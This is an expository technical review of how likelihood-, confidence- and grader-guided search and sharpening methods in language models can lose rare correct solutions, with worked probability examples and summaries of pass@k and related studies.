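# Self-guided search and the loss of unusual correct reasoning in language models and automated research

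## What counts as unusual correct reasoning, and how its loss is measured

A large language model solves a hard problem by writing text, usually intermediate steps followed by an answer. Software draws each piece of the text at random from probabilities that the model computes, so the same model writes different solutions on different runs, some right and some wrong. If nobody is available to check them, developers can choose which to keep using the models' own outputs. For example, they can keep the solution with the highest probability, the answer that most solutions share, or the solution that a second model scores highest. This kind of search is self-guided, and developers also train models on the solutions it selects.

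Self-guided search often raises accuracy, but a procedure that keeps what the model usually writes tends to discard correct solutions that the model almost never writes. This loss is hard to measure, and how often it occurs depends partly on how "almost never" is defined.

### The probability of a whole solution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, p(x₀, …, x_T) = ∏ p(x_t | x₀, …, x_{t−1}) (Karan and Du, 2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*). For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 make a text with probability 0.36. A trajectory is one complete piece of reasoning, from the question to the final answer, and its likelihood is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

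The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks very fast as the solution gets longer. The solutions that Karan and Du sampled from a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics averaged about 600 tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of a model's choice at each token and found values above 0.672 for a fifth of the tokens. At that rate, a 600-token solution has 120 uncertain tokens, which contribute at least 80 units of entropy, so a typical solution has a probability below one in 10²⁴. This is only a rough bound because the figures come from different set-ups, but it is enough to show that even ordinary correct solutions are extremely improbable.

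Likelihood measures how familiar a text is, because training adjusts the token probabilities until text that resembles the training data scores high. A mistake that thousands of students make can therefore score higher than a valid argument in odd notation, which resembles little of that data. The likelihood is just the product of the token probabilities, so calculating it doesn't involve checking whether each step follows from the one before it.

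Familiarity and validity go together to some extent, since most published mathematics is right. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, plotted the likelihoods of one model's solutions to competition problems and found that the correct ones had noticeably higher likelihoods as a group. Karan and Du saw the same tendency but warn that maximizing likelihood is not the best policy for reasoning. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew 100 programs for each of 164 programming problems. At least one program passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. The program with the highest average log-probability per token passed on 44.5%, against 37.7% for a single random sample. Choosing by this average therefore missed a working program on about a third of the problems. Choosing by the summed log-probability,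 which is the actual likelihood, could do slightly worse than choosing at random. One plausible reason is that each additional token can only lower the likelihood, which puts longer programs at a disadvantage.

Another problem is that token probabilities mix several kinds of choice. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates choices of wording, of where the reasoning goes next (such as whether to continue or to go back and reconsider), and of content (such as the number in a result). A trajectory can be improbable because of any of these choices, but only some of them involve ideas.

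### Three meanings of "unusual"

In the plainest sense, reasoning is unusual if the model being studied is unlikely to produce it. This depends on both the model and the problem. A schoolbook technique can be unusual in this sense if a small model rarely uses it.

A solution can also be unusual in its strategy, meaning its main idea rather than its wording. Low likelihood is poor evidence of an unusual strategy. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of the tokens at which a model was most uncertain were used for planning. Most of the rest varied the phrasing. A thousand samples can therefore look diverse but all use the same strategy, and training can make a model's wording more uniform without removing any strategies.

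Reasoning can also be unusual because it is new to the literature. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) try to measure something close to this in *The Alien Space of Science*. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks and scored combinations of blocks for coherence and availability. Coherence estimates whether the blocks could plausibly belong in one paper, and availability estimates whether any community of existing authors is positioned to propose the combination. They look for ideas with high coherence and low availability. Separating the two is useful, but availability is relative to the authors in the collection, and coherence is an average log-likelihood from a model trained on published papers, so the method's estimate of plausibility also reflects familiarity.

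Reasoning can be unusual in one of the three senses without being unusual in the others. For example, a model's most probable research proposal may be one that nobody has published, while a proof it writes once in a thousand attempts may be a standard textbook proof. Evidence that entropy falls during training concerns the first sense and does not by itself show that a strategy has disappeared, let alone that science has lost an idea.

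### A worked example and pass@k

Suppose a model can take 51 routes through a problem. It takes one familiar but wrong route with probability 0.50. Each of the other 50 routes has probability 0.01, and only one of them is valid.

The familiar mistake is fifty times as probable as the valid route, and the valid route is no more unusual than 49 bad ones, so likelihood can't be used to identify it. Choosing an improbable route isn't a reliable method either, because someone who discarded the familiar route and chose at random among the others would be right one time in fifty.

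Routes stand in here for real trajectories, which are far less probable than 0.01. A route is best thought of as all the trajectories that make the same argument in different words, and treating it as a single trajectory hides the effect of how its probability is split among them. Karan and Du give a toy case in which one opening token leads to a single trajectory with probability 0.40, while another leads to two trajectories with probability 0.25 each. The second opening is more probable, at 0.50. If one squares each trajectory's probability before adding, the first opening scores higher, at 0.16 to 0.125. A method that acts on single trajectories can thus reverse the order of the groups, and a strategy with many possible wordings may rank below one with few.

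A single attempt at the example succeeds 1% of the time. With 256 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so at least one succeeds about 92% of the time. These two numbers are the model's pass@1 and pass@256 on the problem. In general, if one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a set of problems is the average over the problems. It can separate models that look identical on the first attempt. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, imagine one model that solves every problem half the time and another that always solves half of the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With more attempts the first climbs toward 100% and the second stays where it is.

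Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n trajectories, at least k of them, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized selections that contain no correct trajectory. Any k of n independent samples behave like k fresh ones, so on average this share equals (1 − p)^k exactly, and the estimate is unbiased. Chen and colleagues proposed it because the obvious shortcut, which puts the observed success rate c/n into the first formula, comes out too low on average. For the example with n = 200 and k = 100, the true value is 63%. The shortcut averages about 55%.

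The samples must be independent draws from the same model on the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a study of coding agents that shares its main title with the paper by Dragoi and colleagues, criticizes evaluations that set n to the number of tests run on one program instead of the number of programs sampled. Pass@k also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how strongly sampling concentrates on the most probable tokens. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best on pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. An apparent loss of rare solutions can therefore come from the sampling settings rather than the model.

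### Sharpening, verifiable rewards and the claim to test

Sharpening means moving probability toward trajectories that a model already favors. Huang and colleagues define it as any process that tilts a model toward responses with higher certainty scores, which come from the model itself and use no outside information. Lowering the temperature is a simple way to approximate sharpening, and training a model on its own most confident answers can make the change permanent.

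*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and describes how the method works. The model writes attempts at a problem, a fixed program tests whether each one succeeds, for instance by matching the answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In the worked example, a sharpening method would normally strengthen the familiar mistake, while RLVR would reward the valid route, but only if the model writes it during training. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR mostly sharpens what the model could already do.

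A model solves some problems by valid reasoning only rarely, but often enough that a few hundred attempts would have a fair chance of including a success. The claim is that steering a model by its own probabilities, agreement among its answers or its own judgments, or training it on what it samples and selects, lowers the chance of valid reasoning on these problems, even where first-attempt accuracy over all problems goes up. The claim fails if that chance holds steady or rises, or if the solutions that disappear had reached the right answer by luck rather than valid reasoning.

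*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) quantifies the claim for RLVR. It defines a boundary problem as one that the base model, the model before RLVR, solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but with a pass@256 above 40%. This corresponds to a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%, a range that includes the worked example. Zhou's account predicts that losses will concentrate on boundary problems, with little change on problems the base model solves easily or almost never, whereas a general fall in diversity would affect problems of every difficulty.

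Zhou sorts the problems with one set of samples and scores the base model with another, a precaution worth copying. If the same 256 samples were used for both, the base model's pass@256 on boundary problems would be 100% by construction, because those problems were chosen for having a correct trajectory among those samples. Any later model could then only match the base model or look worse.

### What pass@k leaves out

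The claim is about valid reasoning, but pass@k counts right answers without checking the reasoning behind them. It also ignores how the answers differ from one another, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes when defining the metric. Suppose the valid route in the example consists of a geometric argument and an algebraic one, each with probability 0.005. If training eliminates the geometric argument and doubles the probability of the algebraic one, p is still 0.01, so pass@k is unchanged at every k even though a strategy has been lost. Detecting such a loss requires sorting the correct solutions by their main idea.

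Guessing inflates pass@k. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right one 99% of the time, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves. Dragoi and colleagues show that tests with numerical answers can have the same problem. On one set of probability problems, the test answers take only 30 different values, and the untrained model reached a pass@k of 100% within 8,192 attempts. Guessing uniformly among 30 values would give a pass@256 of 99.98%.

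Measures that limit credit for lucky answers also limit credit for rare correct reasoning. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32, because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. At k = 32, the worked example scores 27% instead of 92%. Dragoi and colleagues prefer a reliability threshold, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the attempts succeed. They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. As k grows, the weight concentrates near zero, which explains why pass@k gives so much credit to lucky answers at large k. In one of their tests, the untrained model beat the RLVR models at large k, but its score fell sharply once τ rose to 0.025. Some of its success at large k was probably guessing, but a valid line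 of reasoning that the model finds only 1% of the time would fail the same threshold. Telling the two apart requires checking the reasoning itself.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed to inspect it. They argue that base models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete steps. Their metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts a trajectory only if the answer is right and a second model, acting as judge, approves the reasoning. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written steps.) Everything then depends on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 solutions with correct answers, damaged them in controlled ways and asked three judges to assess them. The judges accepted the following shares:

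| Judge | Unedited solution | One wrong number in the steps, right answer | Original steps, wrong final answer | Same wrong answer throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% | 18% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6 | 98% | 98% | 34% | 54% |
| The judge that Wen and colleagues used | 90% | 92% | 71% | 62% |

No judge approved measurably fewer solutions when a number in the middle was wrong. Two judges approved far fewer when the final answer was wrong, but they accepted more when the same wrong value ran all the way through, although these solutions contained more errors. They seem to have given more weight to whether the steps agreed with the answer than to whether the mathematics was correct. CoT-Pass@k also adds little to plain pass@k for newer models: the average gap between the two at k = 64 fell from 19.7 points for an older generation of models to 4.1 for a current one. Some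 of the edits were mild, and a lenient grader might forgive one stray digit. The audit also did not include any lab's strongest models. Still, it undercuts much of the case for treating CoT-Pass@k as a measure of sound reasoning.

A program can check reasoning more reliably where the problem allows it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems in which every quantity and dependency is known, so software can check each step. On problems as long as those in training, right answers and valid steps nearly always occurred together. On the longest test problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid steps, and more than half of these solutions had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. Luck may account for part of this, since the arithmetic is modulo 23 and a model that always answered zero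 would score about 15%. The models had only 124 million parameters, so the percentage will not carry over to large ones. But they had seen only valid reasoning in training, and they reached right answers through invalid steps mainly on the problems they found hardest, which is also where pass@k at large k gets most of its extra successes.

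## Search guided by likelihood and confidence

A model computes token probabilities as it writes, so a search that relies on them needs no checker or second model. These methods differ mainly in how early they discard a solution. Some narrow the choice of tokens at every step, some drop partly written solutions, and some wait until a whole batch of solutions is finished.

### From low temperature to power sampling

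Low-temperature decoding adjusts probabilities one token at a time. At temperature τ, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5 it squares them, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 end up at 0.988 and 0.012. Every token stays possible, but the probability of a solution that needs the less likely token at three such points drops from one in a thousand to about two in a million. As τ approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

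Beam search keeps several partial solutions at once. At each step it extends each of b partial texts by every possible token, calculates the likelihood of each extended text and keeps the b highest. It permanently drops any text ranked below that, however well the text would have continued. In the worked example, a familiar mistake has probability 0.50 and fifty other routes have probability 0.01 each, one of them valid. If the first token determines the route and b is 10, the beam holds the familiar mistake and nine of the other routes after one token. If the familiar mistake can then continue in ten ways, each with a total probability of 0.05, those ten texts displace all the other routes, and the rest of the search goes to ten wordings of the same error. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, ran beam search with ten beams on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three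 sets of questions with fixed answers. It was less accurate than greedy decoding in all nine combinations, by 0.5 to 3.8 points. The models were weak and had no instruction to reason step by step, so this is limited evidence about current models.

Best-of-N by likelihood generates N complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest likelihood score. In the worked example with N = 256, the batch contains a valid solution 92% of the time, but it practically always contains the familiar mistake too, which scores higher. A valid solution can be chosen only if no sample takes the familiar route. The chance of that is 0.5^N, so drawing more samples makes a valid solution less likely to be chosen. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested this kind of selection on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. For one 7-billion-parameter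 base model, choosing by average log-probability per token raised accuracy from 63.1% to 67.2%, while choosing by total log-probability left it at 62.6%. Chen and colleagues had found the same contrast with computer programs. A plausible cause in both cases is that total likelihood penalizes longer texts.

Power sampling doesn't pick a single winner. Karan and Du define a new distribution over complete trajectories,

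π(x) ∝ p(x)^α, with α > 1,

and try to draw from it. At α = 1 this is the model's ordinary distribution, and as α grows the probability piles up on the likeliest trajectories.

Power sampling can favor a different opening from low-temperature sampling, though the two are easily confused. At α = 2, power sampling squares the probability of each trajectory before adding them up for each opening. In Karan and Du's toy case, this favors the opening with a single likely trajectory. Low-temperature sampling instead squares the total probability for each opening, so it favors the opening with two less likely trajectories, whose squared total is 0.25 compared with 0.16.

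Nobody can draw from the power distribution directly, because rescaling it would require a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with Metropolis–Hastings, a standard sampling algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version with probability

min{1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)]}.

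Here q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new text from the old one, and the two q terms correct for some texts being easier to propose than others. The algorithm discards rejected rewrites. In the main experiments, with α = 4, it made ten attempts per block before adding the next, which used about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

If each route in the worked example counts as one trajectory, setting α = 2 reduces the familiar mistake's weight from 0.50 to 0.25 and every other route's weight from 0.01 to 0.0001. The weights add up to 0.255, so the valid route's share is 0.0001/0.255, or about 0.0004.

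| α | Familiar mistake | Valid route | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 0.25% | 47% |
| 2 | 98% | 0.04% | 10% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 0.000016% | 0.004% |

The result is the same if every route has the same number of equally likely wordings. If the numbers differ, the routes' relative probabilities change. At α = 2, the familiar mistake would need 2,500 times as many wordings as the valid route for the two to become equally likely.

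### When sharpening helps

The worked example has a single dominant mistake, and likelihood misleads most in that situation. On ordinary benchmarks, likelier trajectories are more often correct, and sharpening does well. Karan and Du tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH500. Ordinary sampling solved 49.6% of the problems, low temperature 69.0% and power sampling 74.8%. The same model solved 78.5% after training with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm. That training used problems of the same kind as the benchmark. On programming problems, power sampling did better than GRPO, 57.3% to 53.7%. Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH500, but the rest is substantial for a method that uses no training and no checker.

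Their pass@k results fit the table above less well. On MATH500, power sampling stayed above the base model at small k and matched it at large k, while the GRPO model leveled off. If most hard problems resembled the worked example, power sampling at α = 4 should have fallen far below the base model. The curve is an average over 500 problems, so it could hide losses on a few of them. Still, it is evidence against the idea that this kind of search loses rare solutions in general.

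Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give an exact condition for when sharpening helps. Let P(α) be the chance that a draw from the power distribution is correct on a given problem. Then

dP/dα = Cov(correctness, log p) = P(1 − P) δ,

where δ is the average log-likelihood of the correct trajectories minus that of the incorrect ones, both taken under the distribution at that α. The reason is simple. A small increase in α raises the probability of every trajectory whose log-likelihood is above average and lowers the others, so P rises only if the correct ones are mostly above average. In the worked example at α = 1, the correct trajectory has a log-likelihood of −4.6 and the incorrect ones average −2.6. This gives a slope of about −0.02, which is steep for a probability of 0.01.

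If the valid route stays at 0.01 but the mistakes are scattered across 990 wrong trajectories with probability 0.001 each, the model is still wrong 99% of the time. Squaring the probabilities now lifts the valid route from 1% to about 9%, because it is ten times as likely as any single mistake. Sharpening can therefore make a rare correct solution more likely when the mistakes are scattered, though it makes one less likely when the model strongly favors a single mistake. The effect can also change with α. As α grows without limit, only the most likely correct trajectory and the most likely wrong one still matter, so sharpening that helps at first may hurt at higher α.

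Using one exponent for all problems is therefore a compromise. Xiao and colleagues ran power sampling on 20 MATH500 problems with the exponent α set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy on one problem peaked only at α = 16, while another reached 100% at α = 2. Compared with using the best α for each problem, average accuracy was 17 points lower with α = 4 and 13 points lower with α = 2.

They then adjust α separately for each problem. Since the correct answer is unknown, they use agreement among the sampled answers in its place and raise α when the answers with more agreement also have higher likelihood. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 81.4% on MATH500 with this method, but the procedure ends with a majority vote over its samples, so the choice of α may not fully explain the score. In the worked example, half of the samples make the same familiar mistake, which is also the most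 likely route, so the method would raise α and make the valid route even less likely to be sampled.

### What power samplers do in practice

Talwar and colleagues argue that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In Karan and Du's algorithm, rewriting a long stretch of text changes the log-likelihood by tens of units. Differences that large outweigh the correction for how likely each text is to be proposed, particularly at high α, so the acceptance rule comes close to always keeping the likelier version. In runs of 400 steps, the chains moved to a high-likelihood solution and stayed there.

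A faster sampler, Power-SMC, has a similar problem. It extends many partial solutions, called particles, in parallel and gives each a weight that depends on its likelihood. Whenever a few particles carry most of the weight, it copies them and drops those with little weight. Talwar and colleagues followed 64 particles at α = 4. Within 64 tokens of each round of copying, the effective number of particles had fallen from 64 to about 8. By the end of the solution, the particles shared only 6 distinct prefixes. A strategy that opens with an unlikely sentence would have to survive these rounds before the rest of the argument could raise its weight.

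To test how much the theory behind Power-SMC contributes, the researchers replaced the sampler with a crude rule that writes 16 solutions in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most likely and copies them. On a 7-billion-parameter base model, this rule scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. Most of the benefit seems to come from selecting likely text.

The collapse to 6 prefixes need not conflict with Karan and Du's pass@k curves, because it happens within one run and separate runs start from different random draws. Talwar and colleagues report poor pass@k for Power-SMC, but they took the k solutions from the particles of a single run, which is a much harsher test than using k independent runs.

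They then trained models to imitate the power distribution, using the base model's log-probability as the reward. Training avoids the sampler's shortcuts and comes much closer to the power distribution. An instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH500, better than every sampler tested on it. A smaller model did worse than it had with Power-SMC, and the 7-billion-parameter base model collapsed into very short answers. The power distribution favors short texts, and the samplers avoid this collapse partly because they fail to converge.

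Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that Karan and Du's sampler has a separate bias toward short texts. It regenerates text only up to the current length, so if a rewrite ends early, later rewrites can't lengthen the solution again, and the sampler can't produce an argument that needs more text. Theodoropoulos and colleagues fix this by letting every rewrite run to the same maximum length.

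In the training experiment, the instruction-tuned model's pass@k on MATH500 fell as α rose, but at α = 1.5 it was higher at large k than without any sharpening. Talwar and colleagues interpret this as mild sharpening bringing out solutions the model can produce but rarely samples. In the worked example, α = 1.5 would cut pass@256 to 47%, so the gain suggests that scattered mistakes matter more than favorite ones on this benchmark. The finding rests on one model and one benchmark, but it is direct evidence that training toward a model's own likely trajectories can make some rare solutions easier to find.

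### Sharpening before a vote

Developers often combine several solutions by majority vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening the distribution before voting can change which answer wins.

Suppose three correct trajectories have probability 0.15 each and reach the same answer, while one wrong trajectory has probability 0.30. The remaining 0.25 is spread over many unlikely trajectories. The correct answer has a total probability of 0.45, even though the wrong trajectory is the most likely single one. At α = 4, each correct trajectory becomes 0.15⁴ = 0.000506, or 0.00152 for the three together, and the wrong one becomes 0.30⁴ = 0.0081. After rescaling, the correct answer has about 16% and the wrong one about 84%. The correct answer led at first because several separate lines of reasoning supported it, but power sampling applies the exponent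 to each trajectory before adding up their probabilities.

In this example the correct share falls, which pass@k would show. But the vote can also flip to a wrong answer when the correct share rises. Suppose the correct answer has one trajectory with probability 0.20 and two with 0.10, one wrong answer has a single trajectory with 0.21, and 39 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. At α = 4, the combined share of those 39 answers drops to nearly zero. The correct share rises from 40% to 48%, so pass@k improves at every k, but the strongest wrong answer rises from 21% to 52% and wins the vote.

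Yang and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. In one representative setting, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct trajectory from 0.433 to 0.464, but the correct answer's average margin over its strongest rival fell from 0.132 to -0.072.

One experiment, covering three models and three benchmarks, drew eight solutions per problem and compared an unweighted consensus with one weighted according to the power distribution at α = 4. Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine settings, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%. In the three programming settings, which used similarity between programs instead of a vote on answers, two scores improved and one got worse. Since every method used the same eight solutions, the experiment tests the weights and not a sampler that draws new solutions from the power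 distribution.

In the case with the largest drop, a single random solution from the model was correct 21.5% of the time, so the weighted vote did worse than picking one solution at random. Solutions in this experiment could run to 16,384 tokens, and log-likelihoods of texts that long can easily differ by dozens of units. At α = 4, the weight is the cube of the likelihood, so one trajectory may hold nearly all the weight. The vote would then amount to choosing the solution with the highest total likelihood out of eight, which puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues don't attribute the drop to length, but that explanation would be consistent with the poor results that Chen and colleagues got from total log-probability.

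They do identify the related difficulty that the same exponent changes the distribution far more on some problems than on others. For α close to 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sharpened and original distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-likelihood. The distribution barely changes when a problem's solutions have similar likelihoods, but it may collapse onto a single trajectory when their likelihoods vary widely.

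Their repair replaces the likelihood with its rank. Each trajectory receives a rank u between 0 and 1 among the solutions to the same problem, and its weight is multiplied by

exp(β · [1 − (1 − min(u/m, 1))²]).

With the chosen settings, m = 0.75 and β = 1, the multiplier rises quickly through the middle ranks and stops rising for the top quarter. In the flip above, the correct trajectories have a rank of 0.70 and a multiplier of 2.71, while the wrong one has a rank of 1 and a multiplier of 2.72, so the correct answer keeps its three-to-two lead. In the worked example, the valid route falls from 1% to 0.94%, and pass@256 falls from 92% to 91%.

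The repair works largely by keeping the weights close to equal. In the experiments, Yang and colleagues also limit how far the weights can stray from their average, and with eight solutions the likeliest one gets only about one and a half times the weight of the least likely. Compared with the unweighted consensus, scores rose in five settings by at most 1.5 points, stayed the same in one and fell in three by at most 1.0. The repair therefore removed most of the damage from power weighting, but the ranks added little improvement over equal weights.

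### Stopping low-confidence trajectories

Likelihood depends on which tokens the model sampled, whereas confidence usually measures how concentrated the model's predictions were at each position, regardless of which token it sampled. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence in a method called DeepConf. It defines token confidence as the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens at each position. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, so the score is high.

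Confidence is less directly biased against rare solutions than likelihood is. Suppose a trajectory starts with an opening that the model chooses once in a hundred attempts, and the model then assigns high probability to each later step. The trajectory's likelihood includes the factor of 0.01, but its confidence may be as high as that of the familiar route.

DeepConf averages confidence over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole trajectory can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down. It can score a trajectory by its least confident window, by the least confident tenth of its windows or by its last 2,048 tokens. The offline version lets every trajectory finish, keeps either the top 10% or the top 90% by score, and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The online version discards trajectories before they are finished:

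1. The model writes 16 complete solutions to the problem.
2. The software sets a threshold at the score that separates the top 10% of these solutions, or the top 90% in the cautious variant, from the rest.
3. It stops any new solution as soon as the confidence of a window falls below the threshold.
4. It stops sampling when one answer holds 95% of the vote weight or the budget of solutions runs out.

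The gains can be large. On the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.8% with a single solution per problem and 97.0% with an ordinary vote over 512. Keeping only the most confident tenth of those solutions, as judged by their final tokens, raised the score to 99.9%. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 69.6% to 83.9%. With GPT-OSS-120B on the AIME problems, the strict online version used 84.7% fewer tokens than the full vote and was slightly more accurate, at 97.9% against 97.1%.

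But the filter that had done so well on the AIME lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%. This is only about one problem out of 30, but Fu and colleagues report other drops as well and attribute them to the model being confident in wrong answers. They suggest keeping 90% in such cases, which is safer but changes little.

The filter may also remove some good solutions that recover from a false start. Fu and colleagues found that confidence often drops around words such as "wait" and "think again", and they treat these drops as a sign of trouble. But a model also writes such words when it goes back to correct an error, and the resulting low-confidence window can make the online version stop the solution.

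A rare route is at a disadvantage because few solutions take it, even if confidence is unrelated to the route. In the worked example, 512 solutions would include about five valid ones. A filter that keeps a tenth of all solutions without regard to route has a 60% chance of removing every valid one. If one or two remain, about 25 solutions with the familiar mistake outvote them. The filter helps a correct minority only if confidence separates right from wrong solutions strongly enough to reverse that ratio.

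In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) later tested DeepConf's offline filters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 128 solutions per question. Voting with only the most confident tenth was less accurate than an ordinary vote on all three benchmarks. Accuracy fell by about one point on grade-school mathematics, one to two points on competition problems, and seven to eight points on science and mathematics exam questions (from 81.7% to between 73% and 75%). Keeping 90% made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues don't regard the result as a refutation of DeepConf, and point out that a tenth of 128 leaves about 13 votes, while Fu and colleagues had about 51. The model was also much smaller than the ones Fu and colleagues used.

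They also trained a small network to predict correctness from the sequence of confidence values alone. It separated right from wrong solutions better than DeepConf's fixed formulas did, so confidence does carry information about correctness. Most of that information comes near the end of the solution, which is a problem for a method meant to save tokens by stopping solutions early. On a reading-comprehension test with tempting wrong options, neither the network nor the fixed score did much better than chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, although both improved with a 7-billion-parameter one. Confidence was least informative when wrong answers were tempting, which is also when guidance toward a rare correct solution would be most useful.

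### Exploring where the model is unsure

Low confidence can also be a reason to try something else. Luo and colleagues branch at the points where DeepConf would stop. They observed that the most probable first tokens often lead to nearly identical wrong solutions, while a less probable one leads to a correct solution. Their method ranks the possible first tokens and starts solutions from ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, following the Fibonacci sequence, so that similar mistakes don't use up all the attempts. It then continues each solution with the most probable token at every step. If a chosen token's probability falls below 0.2, the method goes back to just before the first such token and tries alternatives.

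One of their examples is the question of what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War have in common. The opening tokens ranked 1, 2 and 3 all led to "diplomatic initiatives" or a close variant, and the one ranked 5 led to treaties. The token ranked 8 led to the correct answer, "historical wars", and the model was far more confident in that answer than in the others. That opening token was unlikely, but after it the model reached the answer easily.

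On a reading-comprehension benchmark, the method backtracked on 28% of questions and corrected a wrong answer in 36.5% of those cases, compared with 18.1% when backtracking at random points. The dips therefore help identify where an alternative is worth trying. The share of responses containing the right answer rose modestly overall, from 52.7% to 54.6%. Most of the benefit came from using varied openings and grouping similar answers. The method still chooses the group of answers with the highest total confidence, so it can reject a correct solution that the model found but gave low confidence.

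Theodoropoulos and colleagues use several levels of sharpening at once. Their method runs three or four chains of power sampling in parallel on the same problem. Chains with a low α have a flat distribution and wander among different solutions, while chains with a high α stay close to the likeliest ones. At intervals, neighboring chains may swap solutions, and the method returns the solution held by the sharpest chain. A swap between a flatter chain with exponent α₁ and a sharper one with exponent α₂ goes through with probability

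min{1, (p(flat) / p(sharp))^(α₂ − α₁)},

where p(flat) and p(sharp) are the likelihoods of the solutions that the two chains currently hold. The software has already computed both, so swaps cost almost nothing.

Running parallel chains with swaps fixes a weakness of single chains, which get stuck. On a recent 9-billion-parameter model, ordinary power sampling was less accurate than standard decoding on most benchmarks, while the parallel version beat both. The extra computation doesn't explain the gain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, parallel chains with swaps reached 78.3% on AIME problems. The same number of chains without swaps reached 76.7%, and a single chain that generated as many tokens reached 75.3%. These comparisons score one returned solution, so they show that the method is better at finding likely solutions. They don't show what happens to rare ones.

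The swap rule suggests that however widely the flat chain explores, it can hardly ever pass on a correct solution that is less likely than the mistake the sharp chain holds. A swap always goes through when the flat chain's solution is the likelier one. In the worked example, suppose that a chain at α = 1 has found the valid route, which has probability 0.01, while its neighbor at α = 4 holds the familiar mistake, which has probability 0.50. The swap then has a probability of (0.01/0.50)³, or 8 in a million.

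## Learned graders and model judges

Likelihood and confidence come from the model that writes the solutions, but developers can also have a second model score the reasoning. A good enough grader would pick out a valid solution however improbable it was. Some graders are trained on labeled solutions. Others, called model judges, are general language models prompted to assess whether a solution is correct. Both kinds learned from examples of reasoning, so they may undervalue an argument that looks unlike those examples.

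### Outcome graders and step graders

An outcome grader estimates the chance that a solution will end in the right answer. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) trained one for competition problems by sampling 100 solutions per problem and labeling each by its final answer. The grader can also score unfinished solutions. Even a perfectly accurate outcome grader can steer a search away from a rare strategy. If the model completes a valid but unfamiliar argument correctly only one time in twenty, its accurate score is 0.05, and the search will favor a route that the model finishes more reliably.

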